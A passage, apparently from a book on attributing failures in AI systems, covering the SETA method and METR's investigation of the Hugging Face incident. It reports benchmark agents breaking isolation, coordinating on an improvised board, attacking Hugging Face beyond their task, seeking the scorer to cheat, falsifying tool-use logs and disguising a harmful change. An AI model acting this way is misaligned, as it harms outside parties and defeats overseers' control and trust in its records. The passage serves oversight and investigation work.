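Developers can also look for weak components by changing a system's input and comparing what each component does. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) applies this method to pipelines of neural networks. Its main example is a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. One network detects objects near the track and sends some of them, such as speed signs, to a specialised classifier.

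The method runs the system on an ordinary picture and then on the same picture with fog, blur or noise added. Each time, it records an execution trace, which includes the modules that ran, their inputs and outputs, and where each output went next. Nobody needs to know the correct output for each picture, because the method compares the two traces using rules for each module. For instance, the detector shouldn't find new objects in the foggy picture, and a classifier should give a sign the same label in both.

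A run counts as a system failure if any module breaks a rule. Each module then gets a failure contribution score:

FC = failing runs in which the module breaks a rule / all failing runs

Each module's share of the blame is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. If the detector breaks a rule in 80 of 100 failing runs and a classifier in 40, their scores are 0.8 and 0.4, so their shares are 67 and 33 per cent. The full method also counts cases where a module runs on one version of the picture but not the other.

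These shares are correlations, as Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge. If fog causes the detector to draw its box in the wrong place, the classifier may receive the wrong part of the picture and change its label. Both scores then rise, even though the classifier processed its input correctly. A tester could find out which component was at fault by giving the classifier the box from the clear picture and the pixels from the foggy one. If the label returned to normal, the fault was probably in the detector.

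The definition of failure is another weakness, because a run can count as a failure even if the system's final output is unaffected. The rules are also handwritten and may not cover every important kind of error. For fog, the published scores for the three modules are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10, which add up to 0.85, but shares calculated with the stated formula would add up to 1.

In a simpler check on three image classifiers, the method estimated each one's accuracy to within 2 points. It ranked the wrong one last, but the two lowest true accuracies differed by only 0.16 points. The method may therefore be good enough to reveal a large weakness but not to rank components that perform about equally well.

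Chowdhury and D'Souza tested vision systems and software that reads text in images, not teams of language-model agents. In principle, a tester could reword a safety report without changing its content, give both versions to a review team and check which agents' lists of concerns changed. The railway pipeline ran deterministically, but a team of agents can give different output on the same input, so the tester would also need baseline reruns, as in the swap test.

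### Reading the record of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

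The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long. They read many messages and some transcript passages themselves, but a model had usually picked out those passages. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and many of them managed their own subagents. Sol searched every transcript twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to alert a human.

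The investigators therefore depended on summaries, which lose detail. Sol's instances wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. They had little time to read the results of the searches on joint projects and team structures, the ones most relevant to what the agents did as a group. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent gave a harmful change a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's account didn't make the deception clear.

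About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were themselves instances of Sol, and nearly all the rest came from an unreleased OpenAI model. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out. A second analysis by another company's model would have been a useful check on the main findings.

To help judge whether their record was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the author of each one. For 93 messages, it found the exact action that produced the message, and the investigators believe it identified the right agent for 6 more. Counting all 99, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all messages that can be traced to an agent is about 95 to almost 100 per cent.

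An earlier check of the same kind had shown that the first 285 or so transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. With the larger set, the investigators could confirm that a name on the board usually referred to one agent throughout. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was part of an agent's name.

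Finding the author of a message is much easier than finding the decisive error in a failed run. The analysis agent could search for the action that produced a message by matching its distinctive text, but identifying a decisive error requires judging what would have happened without it. The figure of 93 out of 100 is therefore not evidence that models have become good at assigning blame.

To infer motives, the investigators had analysis agents tag the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several tags. Ninety-seven seemed to want information about the benchmark's automated scorer or access to it. Other tags were an interest in task solutions or other agents' records (89 agents), direct assignments or a division of labour (25), and helping peers (21). METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

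The tags record the reasons agents wrote down, as Sol interpreted them. They are better evidence than a guess based on actions alone, but an agent's written reasons may not be its actual ones. For example, an agent that joined because others had joined might still write about the scorer. The ranking of motives is even less certain. Sol judged that about 60 per cent of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 per cent in solutions or other agents' records, but the investigators thought the distinction was often ambiguous.

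OpenAI published its own report on the same day. METR had not seen it in advance and did not try to confirm it, so neither report corroborates the other. The two are also not fully independent, since OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation, chose the dates that investigation covered and could remove non-public information from its report. OpenAI also ran its own searches for severe deception, and its researchers told the investigators that they had found nothing notable, though the work was still under way.

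### One agent, the group or the test

METR credits some acts to individual agents. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main message board, and its transcript contains the action and the reasoning that led to it. A later agent with the same task became an important coordinator and, while active, sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that originated with it.

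These findings show what each agent did, but not that the attack depended on either of them. Other agents had begun using a different message board about five hours before PHASEONE10841 created the main one, and it apparently didn't know about theirs. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. If other instances would soon have done what the founder did, removing the founder would have changed little, and no single act would be a decisive error in Zhang and colleagues' sense.

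Some results belong to the group in a stronger sense. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours quickly joined the attack. METR concludes that the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent working alone probably could not have reached. One reason is that some agents risked their own success at the benchmark by running experiments to give the others information.

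The group's decisions also depended on rules, as in the example of the three reviewers. Agents used terms such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to coordinate. In one case, an agent proposed emailing a researcher and asked the others for consent, and one veto stopped the email. In another, an agent announced a higher-stakes step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. The absence of a veto in the log is weak evidence that hundreds of agents agreed, since most probably had no chance to read the message.

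Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed their behaviour. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. An overseer who read only these reservations would expect far fewer agents to join, and a list of participants would not show the reservations at all.

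The test also contributed to the attack. The benchmark's developers estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited in the way the tasks require. According to METR, impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, and large joint projects were possible because tens of thousands of agents were launched at once, some with enough budget to run for days. Many agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. However, the instructions clearly permitted only one approach, and the attack was not part of it.

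This account of the test's role is plausible, but the investigators could not check it by rerunning the same model on solvable tasks, or with proper isolation, and comparing its behaviour. OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model and did not let even its own researchers use it. Without such reruns, nobody can say how much of the behaviour came from the test and how much from the model's dispositions.

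Training is another possible cause. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. The investigation's scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry, which could take weeks or months, would examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had encouraged the behaviour.

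### When the record supports naming one component

To attribute a statement to one agent, an overseer needs an identifier assigned by the scaffold and linked to the exact model version. Names that agents choose are weaker evidence. On the message board, anyone could post under any name, and one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another. At least 19 agents then began publishing cryptographic keys and signing messages. A valid signature showed that the sender had the same key as before, but not which instance the sender was. A scaffold could link keys to instances by giving each instance its own key at the start.

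The overseer also needs a log that the agents can't change, because a log they can edit is poor evidence of what they did. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified some records of their own tool use, though all the cases it found were small tests. Logs should also mark where activity is missing. Some agents lost part of their history when their environment reset to an earlier state, and one of them later found messages it had written but had no record of writing, so the endorsement test would be useless there.

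A log should give more context for an action than for a statement. If an agent deletes a file, the log should show what the agent had read, which agent or person had instructed it, and when each step happened. The transcripts in the Hugging Face case lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. Errors in those estimates could make a copied idea look like an independent invention.

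To attribute a fault, developers must also be able to rerun the system from a saved state. If the system succeeds in 18 of 20 reruns when one agent's step is corrected, and in 2 of 20 when it is left unchanged, that is strong evidence that the step mattered, whereas a single successful rerun could be luck. The developers should repeat the comparison for other suspected steps, since more than one may have been necessary for the failure.

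Sometimes even a perfect log would not trace an outcome to one component. Several agents may each have been ready to take the same step, so that removing any one of them changes nothing. A failure may need contributions from many agents, or a voting rule may produce a verdict that the agents that voted reject. In such cases the outcome should be attributed to the system, including its rules and the conditions in which it ran. Accountability is a separate question about people and institutions. If records are missing or the model is no longer available, investigators should say that the cause is unknown, because blaming the system would imply that they had ruled out a single component.

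For the three reviewers, an accurate report would be: "The panel's rule produced the verdict 'safe'. Two of the three agents judged the system not safe, one because of the monitor and one because of the system's capability."
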